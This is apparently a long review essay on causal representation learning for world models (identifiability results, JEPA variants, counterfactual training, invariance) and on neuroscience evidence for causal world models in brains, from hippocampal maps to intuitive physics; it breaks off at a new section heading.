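A weather station's records can include a column for storms, but a camera records only pixels, and no single pixel represents a storm. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover both the variables and the causal links between them from raw data. *Causal Representation Learning*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the field's theoretical core as identifiability, the problem of determining what one must assume about the data to recover the hidden causal structure.

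*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, 2023) introduces the difficulty with a cocktail party. Several people talk at once, and microphones around the room record mixtures of their voices. The task is to recover each voice from the recordings alone. The classical method, independent component analysis, searches for signals that are statistically independent of one another. It works if every recording is a weighted sum of the voices and at most one voice has a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution.

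It fails if the mixing can be an arbitrary smooth function, as when a camera turns a scene into pixels. We can stretch the scale of each of two independent sources until its values follow a standard bell curve. Plotted against each other, the stretched values form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. We then rotate the cloud by 45 degrees, so that each new coordinate is an equal mixture of both sources, and undo the stretching. The resulting coordinates each mix two speakers, but they are independent, have the same distributions as the original sources, and account for the recordings just as well, because every step is reversible.

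In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues similarly proved that, without further assumptions, no method can find "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images alone. These representations are meant to keep factors such as an object's shape and colour in separate coordinates. Causal variables are even harder to find because they need not be independent of one another.

A change in one source can break the tie. If the first speaker's signal becomes twice as strong on the stretched scale, the true sources remain independent, but the two 45-degree mixtures now have a correlation of 0.6. An algorithm with recordings from before and after can reject the mixtures. Researchers have used several kinds of extra information in this way:

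- **Interventions.** Setting one variable from outside changes one mechanism, whereas in mixed-up coordinates it appears to change several.
- **Time.** Causes come before their effects, and the way a variable depends on its own past can distinguish it from a mixture.
- **Sparse mechanisms.** If each variable depends on only a few others, a mixture will usually appear to depend on too many. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* describes this assumption, combined with data from changing conditions, as a response to the same problem in genomics.
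- **Known actions.** The learner does not have to know what each action affects. It only has to know which action was taken, because that sorts the data into different conditions.

World models usually come with recorded actions, so the last of these is the most useful for them.

### A theorem for world models with known actions

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, proved an identifiability theorem for JEPA, LeCun's architecture that predicts representations instead of pixels. They assume that a hidden state with d variables generates the observations:

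sᵢ(t) = fᵢ(parents of sᵢ at time t − 1, action at t − 1, noise εᵢ(t)), and x(t) = g(s(t)).

Here sᵢ is the i-th hidden variable, its parents are the variables that directly affect it, and x is the image. The encoder turns x into d learned coordinates z. Training maximises the predicted probability of the next z given the previous z and the action, plus λ times the entropy of z. The entropy term rewards spread-out representations, which prevents the encoder from discarding information.

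The theorem assumes the following:

- The noise terms are independent of one another and of the previous state and action.
- Each variable depends only on the previous time step, so nothing affects anything else within a single moment.
- The function g is smooth and invertible, so the image contains enough information to recover the whole state.
- The actions vary the mechanisms enough. Write qᵢ for the log-probability of sᵢ(t) given its causes. For any state there must be 2d + 1 actions for which the first and second derivatives of all the qᵢ, taken as differences from one baseline action, form an invertible 2d × 2d matrix.
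- The encoder is smooth and training reaches the global optimum, with λ greater than 1.

The conclusion is that each learned coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one true variable, though the coordinates may differ from the true variables in order and scale.

The number 2d + 1 comes from a standard argument in this field. Suppose the learned model, like the true one, predicts each coordinate separately given the past. Its log-probability then has no cross-derivative between any two coordinates zⱼ and zₖ. Writing this in terms of the true variables gives

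Σᵢ [ qᵢ″ · (∂sᵢ/∂zⱼ)(∂sᵢ/∂zₖ) + qᵢ′ · ∂²sᵢ/∂zⱼ∂zₖ ] + c = 0,

where c does not depend on the action. There is one such equation for every action. Subtracting the baseline action's equation from 2d others removes c and leaves 2d equations for 2d unknowns, namely the products and second derivatives of the sᵢ. If the matrix is invertible, all the unknowns are zero, so no true variable depends on two learned coordinates.

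When the noise follows a bell curve, actions must change both a variable's average outcome and its spread to meet the condition. If they change only the average, the second derivatives never vary and half the matrix is zero. If they change only the spread, the two halves of the matrix are proportional. The matrix is not invertible in either case.

The harbourmaster's logbook violates the assumption about noise, because the radio warnings made his pushes correlate with unobserved causes of the weather.

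### What happens when the assumptions fail

Liu and colleagues built a version of JEPA based on this theorem, called A-JEPA, and tested it on simulated systems with five to ten hidden variables. They matched each learned coordinate with a true variable and averaged the rank correlations, so a perfect score is 1. A-JEPA scored about 0.90 to 0.96. It scored 0.86 with only five distinct actions and 0.96 with fifty. The theorem requires 11 actions for a system with five variables, so the method seems to degrade gradually when the theorem's conditions aren't met. Hiding parts of the observation reduced the score much more, from 0.96 to 0.53. Restricting actions to changing only the average or only the spread also reduced it.

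Finding the causal arrows was harder than finding the variables. When the method scored about 0.96 on recovering the variables, its graph reached an F1 score of at most about 0.70. (F1 combines the share of claimed arrows that are real with the share of real arrows found.) The method claimed few false arrows but missed many real ones, and it made more errors as the number of variables grew.

Tests on images from four simulated control tasks illustrated mixing. On one task, an existing JEPA-style model called PLDM retained nearly all the information about the state, since a decoder could account for 98.9 per cent of the state's variance. But the model's individual coordinates matched the true variables with a score of only 0.485. Somebody who read one coordinate as the position of an object would be misled, even though the coordinates together encoded that position.

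Liu and colleagues also trained A-JEPA on videos of three types of robot and tested it on two others without adaptation. Its predictions 20 steps ahead still had an R² above 0.90, while the two comparison models deteriorated much more. This is encouraging, but the score compares each model's predictions with its own encoding of the later images, so a model could also score well if its encoding left out whatever is hard to predict.

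Whether it is safe to assume that objects don't affect each other within a single time step depends on how often they are observed. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) simulated six objects in a ring, each affecting the next, and varied how many stages of this chain happened between observations. With one stage per observation, their method recovered the direct links almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.999. F1 fell to 0.549 with two stages and 0.337 with four. If A affects B and B affects C before the next observation, the data look the same as if A had affected both directly. The method could still tell which objects each one eventually affected, with an F1 of at least 0.89. The prediction error barely changed, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

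### Sparse connections

One way to build causal structure into a world model is to penalise connections between its parts, in the hope that only the real ones remain. SPARTAN (Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this with the attention links between objects, according to Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) in *Causal-JEPA*. They chose not to assume that the whole system is sparse, because other researchers had found that assumption too restrictive.

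Resani and Shi tested whether sparsity leads a model to the right connection. They simulated four objects in a ring and three irrelevant variables. An action struck one object, and the effect then spread. During training, a hidden factor correlated the irrelevant variables with the action (0.95), and at test time they reversed this correlation. A model that could connect each action to only one variable connected it to an irrelevant one in every test case.

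Training it to predict the action's effects did not help, because later steps could move the effect to wherever it was needed. When trained on which variable responded first, it found the right object in 99.95 per cent of cases, but another setting was also changed in this run, without a separate control. The model with the lowest prediction error had no component for representing where an action enters. These experiments did not test SPARTAN itself, but they are evidence that a penalty on connections can make a graph simpler without making it correct.

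### Objects

Another approach divides the scene into objects. An encoder assigns each object its own list of numbers, called a slot, and the world model predicts how the slots change. Such a model can still learn the shortcut of extrapolating each object's motion and ignoring the others. Nam and colleagues' Causal-JEPA discourages this by hiding some objects during training. A hidden object appears only in the first frame, to show which object is missing, and the model has to infer the rest of its path from the other objects. The model also has to predict the future of the whole scene.

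The world model was tested on CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects with questions about them. It extended each video from 128 frames to 160, and a separate network learned to answer questions from the resulting trajectories. Hiding four objects raised overall accuracy to 89.4 per cent, from 82.8 per cent for an otherwise identical model with no hidden objects. Accuracy on counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened without a certain object, rose from 47.7 to 68.8 per cent. With a different encoder, hiding two objects raised counterfactual accuracy from 41.1 to 60.2 per cent, but hiding four reduced it to 34.1 per cent. The benefit is therefore large but depends on someone tuning settings such as the number of hidden objects.

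The other test was Push-T, in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position by planning with the world model:

| World model | Numbers per frame | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, which uses image patches | 75,264 | 91.3% |
| DINO-WM's predictor with object slots | 768 | 60.7% |
| JEPA predictor with object slots | 768 | 76.0% |
| Causal-JEPA | 768 | 88.7% |

Dividing the scene into objects made planning much worse, but Causal-JEPA's training method recovered most of the lost performance. Its main advantage over DINO-WM, which doesn't divide the scene into objects, was speed. Planning 50 attempts took 673 seconds with Causal-JEPA and 5,763 seconds with DINO-WM, though DINO-WM succeeded slightly more often.

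Nam and colleagues use "causal" in their method's name to mean predictive links from past to future that stay stable when objects are hidden, and they do not guarantee that the method finds true causes. In the barometer example, if you hide the storm and ask a model to infer it from a fallen needle, the best answer is 0.79, which is correct for seeing the needle fall but not for pushing it. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) likewise distinguishes object-level models, which divide up the state, from causal models, which have to capture how interventions change it.

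### Running the same moment twice

As an alternative, Resani and Shi change the simulated events rather than the model's input. They save the complete state of a simulator, including its random numbers, and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action such as doing nothing. The difference between the two futures is the effect of the action in that particular case. Their method, Do-JEPA, trains the world model to predict this difference.

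Counterfactual data from a simulator are richer than any ordinary record of interventions, because a simulator can rerun the same event with one condition changed. Suppose a barometer indicated a storm on a day that stayed clear. A simulator could rerun that day with a storm to identify the fault. A stuck barometer would still indicate a storm, while one that reads backwards would indicate clear weather.

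To measure the benefit, the researchers trained a control model on both futures without training it to compare them. On Push-T, learning the comparison reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4 per cent, measured in each model's own representation. When they translated the predictions into the block's physical movement, the reduction was 13.5 per cent for models trained and tested on natural action sequences. On a block-pushing task with a simulated robot finger, learning the comparison reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20 per cent when they changed the block's mass and friction.

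Paired training made ordinary predictions of what happens next 51 to 53 per cent less accurate. Using it only to fine-tune an existing model avoided this loss but also reduced the gain under changed physics to 13 per cent. When Resani and Shi added paired training to a planner, better predictions of effects did not produce noticeably better plans, and the planner's success rate stayed within three percentage points of the original.

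The method also needs a simulator that researchers can stop and restore to exactly the same state. Two trials with a real robot never start from exactly the same state, so the difference between their outcomes includes more than the effect of the action.

### Getting structure out of a trained predictor

*World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) describes PSI, a Stanford NeuroAI Lab method that first trains a large general predictor and then extracts structure from it. The predictor has 7 billion parameters and learned from 3 million video clips. Given any set of patches from a clip, it assigns probabilities to what the other patches might contain.

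The researchers extract structure by making small edits and measuring how the predictions change:

- To find how a point moves, they add a faint dot to it in one frame and look for the place in the next frame where the predicted probabilities change most.
- To find an object's boundaries, they move one patch of it and see which other pixels move along.
- To find distances, they shift the imagined camera sideways. Near things move further across the image than distant ones.

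They then convert the results into new inputs and continue training. In the reported experiments, they did this for motion, training the existing model on another 0.5 trillion tokens (the units into which it divides its data) so that it could predict motion first and then the next frame.

On real videos, the motion estimates tracked points more accurately than SEA-RAFT, a system trained on labelled examples, with 65.2 per cent of positions within the benchmark's error thresholds against 58.7 per cent. On synthetic videos, SEA-RAFT was more accurate, with 84.6 per cent against 81.7 per cent. Adding motion raised the overlap between predicted and true object boundaries from 0.58 to 0.65. It also improved predictions of frames half a second ahead, reducing a standard error score from 307 to 173 on YouTube videos and from 223 to 198 on another set. Without motion, the model often predicted that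 nothing would move. Some of the gain may come from the extra training.

The PSI paper calls editing a patch an intervention and writes it in Pearl's do notation. This seems fair in the bowling example, where the model predicted that the pins would stay up after the researchers moved the ball aside. But the model treats an edited patch as evidence, just like a real one. If you paste an open umbrella into a street scene, a good predictor of ordinary video should assign rain a higher probability, although umbrellas do not cause rain. PSI's edits give causal answers when no hidden factor links the edited patch to the rest of the scene, but the model cannot be used to confirm when this condition holds.

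### Built-in structure or more data?

In *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024) argue for designing causality into large world models. They want a single model that can predict the consequences of actions for many robots, tasks and environments. Recordings labelled with actions are scarce and expensive, so such a model will have to learn largely from internet video. They argue that it needs causal methods to use this video properly, because video alone shows what occurs together, not what an intervention would do. They also cite the hallucinations and weak multi-step reasoning of models such as GPT-4 as signs of missing causal understanding. The reasoning example is less convincing now, because newer models are much better at multi-step reasoning without built-in causal graphs.

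The strongest evidence against this position comes from earlier attempts to make networks robust. Invariance methods train a network on data from several environments, such as scans from several hospitals, and penalise it for using patterns that hold in only some of them. Researchers hoped that the remaining patterns would be causal. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many methods for coping with new environments, using seven collections of images. When they tuned ordinary training with equal care, no method beat it by more than about one percentage point on average.

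A later test, *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024) by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, used known variables and also found no advantage in restricting predictors to causes. It compared predictors that used only plausible causes of an outcome with predictors that used all available information, on 16 tasks in areas such as health and employment. The predictors that used everything were more accurate in every task, in both familiar and new settings. This may be because non-causal information often remains useful in a new setting. A barometer's needle does not cause storms, for example, but a forecaster who ignored it would do worse in most climates. Dropping non-causal information improves accuracy only if its correlation with the outcome changes enough between settings, and in these tasks it apparently did not.

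Resani and Shi's results help to explain when invariance does work. They trained a model of Push-T in which an irrelevant variable was strongly correlated with the outcome, and then reversed the correlation. Penalising the model whenever that variable affected its predictions lowered its error under the reversed correlation by 44 and 55 per cent in two runs, and raised its error under familiar conditions by only about 4 per cent. The model in this experiment was given the physical variables. When it had to learn its own representation from pixels, a similar penalty made its predictions less accurate. The penalty applied equally to every direction in the representation, although two directions accounted for nearly all of the physical error. These results support the idea behind invariance but suggest that one has to find the right variables first, which causal representation learning can so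 far do only in fairly simple settings.

Supporters of scale can therefore argue that designers should leave the structure out. DINO-WM planned best without representing objects separately. PSI's structure emerged from a general predictor, which kept improving as researchers scaled it from 100 million to 7 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues concede an important part of this argument. They call it a misconception that predictive models cannot be causal, because a predictor trained on suitable interventions can learn the effects of actions without an explicit causal theory.

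But this concession depends on the data including interventions, and more data of the same kind does not add them. A thousand logbooks like the harbourmaster's would mislead a network as badly as one does. The network needs some interventions that had nothing to do with the forecast. Scale helps a network learn causal structure to the extent that it adds such cases, as A-JEPA's improvement with more varied actions also suggests.

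A robot can carry out interventions by trying things out, and Gupta and colleagues recommend research on how it should choose its experiments. Researchers modeling an epidemic or an economy have far fewer opportunities to experiment, since nobody can run the same month twice with different policies. Their results therefore depend much more on causal assumptions, and Gupta and colleagues point out that the data often cannot verify these assumptions.

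## How does the brain model the world, and is its model causal?

The brain can guide the design of causal world models only if its own models are causal. There is strong evidence that brains contain maps and make predictions, but it does not establish whether they also represent cause and effect.

### Maps

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran rats through a maze once a day. Rats that found food at the end made fewer wrong turns as the days went by. Another group found no food for ten days and improved only slightly. When food appeared on the eleventh day, these rats made about as few wrong turns on the twelfth as the rats that had found food from the start. They had learned the layout without any reward, which Tolman called latent learning.

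Tolman and Honzik also built a maze with a short, a medium and a long route to the food. The short and medium routes shared their final stretch. When a barrier closed that stretch, most rats ran into it on the short route, went back, and took the long route without trying the medium one. Apparently they had worked out that the barrier closed both. An animal with nothing but habits would have tried its next-best habit first. (A better-known experiment from 1946, in which rats took a new shortcut towards the food, is weaker evidence because a lamp hung over the goal.)

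*Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* recounts how these results raised the question of where in the brain such a map might be. In the 1970s John O'Keefe recorded from neurons in freely moving rats and found place cells in the hippocampus, each of which fires mainly when the animal is at a particular spot. The neighbouring entorhinal cortex contains grid cells, which fire at many spots arranged in a hexagonal lattice, and boundary cells, which fire near walls, according to *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*.

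Place cells also fire when the animal is somewhere else. While a rat rests, they often fire in rapid sequences, called replay, that retrace a path it has taken, forwards or backwards. In 2010 Anoopum Gupta and colleagues found that some sequences joined parts of a maze into a path the rat had never run. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported in 2013 that sequences just before a rat set off tended to lead to where it expected food, which suggests planning. But in 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues found that replay in their task reflected past visits and did not predict where the rat would go next, so replay may serve mostly to store memories.

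### The successor representation

In 2017 Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman proposed that the hippocampus stores a successor representation. This is a matrix M that gives, for each pair of places, how often the animal can expect to visit s′ if it starts from s:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ].

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the animal is at s′ after t steps and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later visits. Suppose a rat always runs along a track from A through B to C, where the run ends, and γ is 0.5:

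| Rat is at | Expected visits to A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On this theory, each place cell encodes how often the animal is expected to visit that cell's place in the near future (George, de Cothi and colleagues, 2023, *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*). The cell for C should therefore fire weakly at A, more at B and most at C. Real place fields do stretch backwards like this as a rat learns a one-way track. In *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, de Cothi and Barry (2020) built a version of the matrix from boundary cells. It accounted well for how place and grid cells respond when experimenters stretch a room or insert a barrier.

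There is some evidence from people too. In *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*, Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) repeatedly showed volunteers a sequence of four items in different positions. When they then showed a single item from the middle of the sequence, activity appeared in the parts of visual cortex that represent the positions of the later items, but not in those for the earlier ones.

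To find the value of a place, the animal multiplies that place's row of the matrix by the reward at each place. Food worth 8 at C makes A worth 2. If the food moves to B, A is immediately worth 4, with no new learning about the track. This explains latent learning well, since a rat can build the matrix while wandering and use it as soon as it finds food.

Detours are harder to explain with the successor representation. If a barrier goes up between B and C, the row for A still lists 0.25 expected visits to C, and the rat has to run the track again, or replay it, to correct the entry. Tolman's rats, however, avoided the medium route without trying it first. People seem to be somewhere in between. In a 2017 experiment by Ida Momennejad and colleagues, volunteers adjusted their choices both when rewards changed and when the states led to different states, but they adjusted better to the change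 in rewards, as the theory predicts.

The matrix also combines the structure of the world with the animal's habits. M(A, C) may be high because every path from A leads to C, or because this rat usually chooses to go there. An animal with only the matrix could predict where it would probably end up but not what would happen if it did something unusual, so in Pearl's terms the matrix mostly represents association.

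### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

In any city with a regular street grid, walking one block south, then one east, one north and one west brings you back to where you started. Someone who knows this has to learn only what stands on each corner. In *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) proposed that the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex use such regularities by storing structure and content separately. In one of their illustrations, an 18-step walk visits every point of a small graph, and knowing its rules is enough to infer all 42 links.

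Their machine is a neural network that receives only its observations and the actions it takes. It has to predict the next observation:

- It updates g, a code for its abstract location, through connection weights that depend on the action.
- It uses g to retrieve from memory what it last observed there, which becomes its prediction.
- It then receives the actual observation, x. Errors in g build up over a long walk, so it also looks up places where it observed something similar and uses them to correct g.
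- It combines g and x into a memory, p, and stores this by strengthening the links between units that are active together.

The memories change at every step and are specific to one environment, while the weights that update g change slowly over many environments and so capture what these environments have in common. In a family tree, for example, "uncle" has to change g in the same way as "father" followed by "brother". After training on many such trees, the machine could learn that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's mother, and correctly name Fran as Bob's niece without having seen that link.

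Whittington and colleagues identify g with the medial entorhinal cortex and p with the hippocampus. After training on random walks, many g units fired in grids and many p units resembled place cells, without being designed to. The theory also makes a falsifiable prediction about place cells. When a rat enters a different room, the locations where its place cells fire change, apparently at random. If each place cell combines grid input with sensory input, its new firing location should tend to be one where the same grid cells are active.

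The researchers checked this in recordings from seven rats and four mice. For each pair of a grid cell and a place cell, they measured how strongly the grid cell fired at the place cell's preferred spot, then correlated these values between two environments. Under strict criteria for including cells, the correlation was 0.32 in the rats (115 pairs) and 0.27 in the mice (64 pairs), both above chance, compared with 0.31 in the model. This supports the claim that grid cells constrain where place cells' preferred spots move. It gives much weaker support to the model's particular algorithm, which learns its slow weights by backpropagation, which brains may not use.

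Unlike the successor representation, the machine makes a separate prediction for each action, so it is closer to a transition function. It also keeps structure separate from content, which resembles the way a causal model keeps its mechanisms separate. But the structure it learns need not be causal. It handles "niece" and "three places higher in the ranking" exactly as it handles a step north, even though neither relation means that one item caused the other.

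### Predicting the effects of one's own movements

Signals from the limbs reach the brain too late to guide fast movements. Theories of motor control therefore hold that the brain has forward models, which *Predictive Technologies* describes as internal models that predict the consequences of actions. In the usual formulation, the forward model receives a copy of each motor command, and the brain corrects the prediction when sensation arrives:

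estimate = prediction + K × (sensation − predicted sensation).

K is larger when the senses are more reliable than the prediction.

In the late 1990s, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues had people use a robot to stroke their own palms. The touch felt less ticklish than the same touch from the robot alone, but it became more ticklish as the experimenters increased the delay between the movement and the touch. In 2003, Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues pressed on people's fingers and asked them to match the force by pressing on the same finger with their other hand. People pressed too hard, presumably because the brain discounts sensations it predicts. They were fairly accurate when they controlled the force with a joystick, which breaks the usual link between pressing and feeling.

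A forward model is causal in a limited sense, because it predicts the result of an intervention, namely a motor command. A baby that waves its arms for no particular reason gets data about the effects of such interventions. However, the baby's model covers only its own body and whatever it can move.

### Predictive coding and active inference

Predictive coding extends the idea from movement to perception. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 version, higher visual areas predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower areas send back the prediction error. The higher areas then adjust their estimates until the error is small.

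Some of this theory has held up. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues had mice run through a virtual corridor and found neurons in visual cortex that responded when the scene froze while the mouse kept running. It is less clear whether the whole cortex has separate neurons for predictions and errors, as the theory requires. People often cite the weaker response to expected images as support, but neurons that respond less after repeated stimulation would produce a similar effect.

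Active inference, which Thomas Parr presented in Tübingen, goes further. Karl Friston, who developed it, argues that perception and action both reduce a quantity called variational free energy. For an observation o, hidden states s and the brain's current beliefs q(s), it is

F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ) − ln p(o).

The KL term measures how far the beliefs are from those Bayes' rule would give. The other term measures how surprising the observation is. Perception can reduce only the KL term, by changing beliefs, while action can change the observation.

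In the barometer example, a brain that puts the chance of a storm at 0.3 and sees the needle fall has a free energy of 1.64. Raising its belief to 0.79 reduces this to 1.08, the lowest value that perception alone can reach. But if it pushes the needle back up and treats the new position as evidence, its belief in a storm falls to 0.05 and its free energy to 0.42, even though the weather has not changed. A brain whose model represented the push as an intervention would not make this mistake, but the formula does not require the model to represent it that way.

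Full models of active inference also include preferences, represented as observations the agent expects to make. This makes the general theory almost impossible to refute, because nearly any behaviour is optimal under some set of expectations. Friston himself has said that the underlying principle cannot be falsified. A specific model can fail a test if its expectations are fixed in advance, so evidence for active inference has to come from testing such models.

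### Children and the blicket detector

The best evidence that people reason about causes comes from behaviour. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, studies causal reasoning in children with a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it.

In 2001 she and her colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds one of two demonstrations:

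- Object A set off the box alone, object B failed alone, and the two together set it off twice.
- Object A set off the box three times alone. Object B failed once and then worked twice, also alone.

In both demonstrations, B was on the box three times, and the music played on two of them. The children usually called B a blicket only if it had made the music play by itself, so they were not just counting how often the music played when B was on the box. In another version, children had to make the music stop without having been shown how, and they tended to remove the right object. They were predicting the effect of an intervention from what they had observed.

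An associative learner could reproduce some of this if objects competed for associative strength. In 2004, David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik reported results that are harder to explain this way. In their task, A and B set off the box together, and then A set it off alone. If one object in six is a blicket, Bayes' rule puts the probability that B is a blicket at 0.55 after the first demonstration and back at 0.17 after the second. If five in six are blickets, the probability falls only from 0.86 to 0.83. Four-year-olds' judgements of B also depended on how common blickets were.

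Children also insisted on trying the objects themselves, Gopnik says in Sandusky's *Racing for Cause* (2024): "They don't want to watch, they want to do." In the same article, University of Pennsylvania neuroscientist Konrad Kording says "we have absolutely no clue" how the brain works out causes, and Dhanya Sridhar says people tend to see a cause when one event merely happens to follow another.

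### The physics engine

In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people understand physical scenes using something like the physics engine in a video game. Volunteers looked at towers of blocks and judged whether they would fall. The researchers' model simulated each tower many times from slightly different starting positions, to imitate imprecise vision, and averaged the results. It matched people's judgements better than exact physics did, partly because, like them, it tended to predict that a precarious but stable tower would fall. If people do have such an engine, it is a causal model, because it can simulate what would happen if a block were removed.

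In 2016, Jason Fischer and colleagues looked for brain regions involved in physical reasoning using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Volunteers in the scanner saw towers of blocks and judged either where the blocks would land or whether more of them were blue or yellow. Several frontal and parietal regions, now known as the physics network, responded more to the question about falling. These regions overlap with ones that respond to difficult tasks of many kinds. In *Intuitive physical and domain-general reasoning are dissociable in the human brain* (2025), Pramod, Hutchinson and Kanwisher conclude from a preregistered study of 20 people that the two systems can be told apart. However, *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects* (2026) still treats whether physical reasoning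 relies on specific resources as an open question.

A physics engine should represent the future as well as the present. In another 2025 study, Pramod and colleagues showed people short videos in which one object was about to hit or miss another. Activity patterns in the physics network distinguished the two outcomes before they happened, across different types of scene. Because fMRI averages over many thousands of neurons, it cannot show whether the same neurons are involved in recognising physical events, predicting them and planning actions.

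In *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026) studied this using electrodes in the parietal lobes of two paralysed men, but recorded individual neurons in only one. In the falling-towers task, many of this man's neurons fired more for the physics question than for the colour question. A decoder trained on this difference could also tell videos of physical events from videos of social ones, with up to 91.7 per cent accuracy.

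He then watched a cylinder roll towards a bowl or a cube fly towards a mug. The activity of neurons that preferred physics in both earlier tasks predicted a collision about 400 milliseconds before contact. At that point, a decoder trained on these neurons in one scene was 71.9 per cent accurate in the other. Decoders using neurons with the opposite preference did not generalise between the scenes, even when the researchers compared equal numbers of each type.

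The link to action was weaker. A decoder could tell with up to 95 per cent accuracy whether the man intended to touch or to pull a knob. But physics-preferring neurons were not significantly better at this than an equal number of control-preferring ones, and the overlap between physics-preferring and action-responsive neurons was no greater than expected by chance. Of 262 neurons or small groups of neurons recorded in all the tasks, 49 met the criteria for physics, prediction and action, which was more than expected by chance. "Unified" still seems a strong word, as the man never had to use a prediction to choose an action. Bougou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the functions separately and that they can't establish from their recordings whether the region is necessary for any of them.

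### Learning the rules of a video game

In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) looked for something closer to explicit causal rules. They scanned the brains of 32 people while each person worked out the rules of six simple video games by playing them. In the games, coloured squares push, chase or destroy one another.

The researchers compared the scans with a program called EMPA. An earlier paper, *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), had tested it against 300 people on 90 games. EMPA has a "theory" of each game, which covers the types of object in it, what happens when two objects touch, and how to win. It revises this theory by approximate Bayesian inference and plans by using it to simulate the game. The main alternative to EMPA was a Double DQN, a model-free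 network that learns how good each action is without learning the game's rules.

Tomov and colleagues found that activity in the prefrontal cortex matched EMPA's theory, and that activity in prefrontal and visual areas matched revisions to the theory. During revisions, information appeared to flow from the front of the brain to the back. They interpret this to mean that the prefrontal cortex uses the theory to predict what the player will see, and that errors in visual areas then prompt revisions. But players usually revise their theory just after something unexpected happens, so it is hard to tell whether the activity reflects the revision or only surprise.

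The effect is also small. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and measured how well each model's features predicted activity over the whole cortex. The average correlation was 0.013 for EMPA, 0.005 for the Double DQN and 0.029 for a general model trained on images and text. Even a correlation of 0.029 corresponds to less than 0.1% of the variance, though fMRI is noisy and the average includes regions that nobody expects to represent the rules.

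In *Reason to Play* (2026), Botos, Kumar and colleagues, including Tomov, found a larger gap. Representations from large language models predicted brain activity about ten times better than EMPA's theory did. But these representations seem to have captured what was on the screen, not the rules. Cutting the models' record of earlier play to a tenth or removing hints about how such games work barely affected the result. The theory features also left out EMPA's planning and exploration.

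Botos and colleagues also compared how people and programs played. Seven of the eight language models came closer than EMPA to the number of steps people took to win a level for the first time. But to win a level again, people needed a median of 32 steps, EMPA 34, the language models between 45 and 88, and the Double DQN 189. The models that best predicted brain activity were less like people than EMPA in how efficiently they reused what they had learned, so a good fit to brain activity is weak evidence that a brain and a model share the same rules.

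### Simulation or shortcuts?

Someone watching a ball roll towards a mug could simulate its path moment by moment or use a rule of thumb, such as "if it is heading for the mug and nothing is in the way, it will hit". Both methods predict the collision before it happens, so the parietal recordings are compatible with either. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites recent experiments in which people's physical judgements relied on an efficient but rather inflexible mapping from what they saw to what they did. *When it all falls down* describes a "mental physics engine" but leaves open whether it works by simulation, rules or a combination of the two.

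If the brain predicts by simulation, its activity should reflect the intermediate states. In the macaque study, monkeys learned to intercept a moving ball that disappeared from view, and activity in their frontal cortex tracked the ball's position while they could not see it. This is perhaps the most direct evidence for simulation so far. But following one ball in a practised game is far simpler than working out how a tower of blocks will fall, and people may well simulate in some situations and take shortcuts in others.

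### Causes or reliable predictors?

None of these brain studies distinguishes a cause from a reliable predictor. A ball's path towards a mug both predicts the collision and causes it. The hand movements in *Decoding the physics of observed actions in the human brain* (Wurm and Erigüç, 2025) also both predict and cause their effects on objects, such as a stick breaking. The study looked for separate neural representations of body movements and of these effects.

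In 2005 Ajay Satpute and colleagues showed people the same pairs of words and asked either whether one thing causes the other or whether the two are associated. The causal question produced more activity in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex. This could equally reflect a neural code for causes or the extra thought that the question requires.

A better test would resemble the barometer example. One group of volunteers could learn that a hidden switch turns on a lamp and then a buzzer, so the lamp predicts the buzzer perfectly without causing it. A second group could learn that the lamp sets off the buzzer. Each volunteer would then sometimes see the lamp come on and sometimes turn it on by hand. If a brain region represents causes, it should still predict the buzzer when volunteers in the second group turn on the lamp, but not when those in the first group do. If it represents only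 reliable predictors, its predictions should be the same in both groups.

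## Does evidence from the brain help to build better or safer world models?

Even without a finished theory of the brain, engineers can copy a design they suspect it uses and measure whether the resulting model learns faster or predicts better. Those measurements don't show whether the model is also safer, and most experiments so far address performance.

### Transformers and the hippocampus

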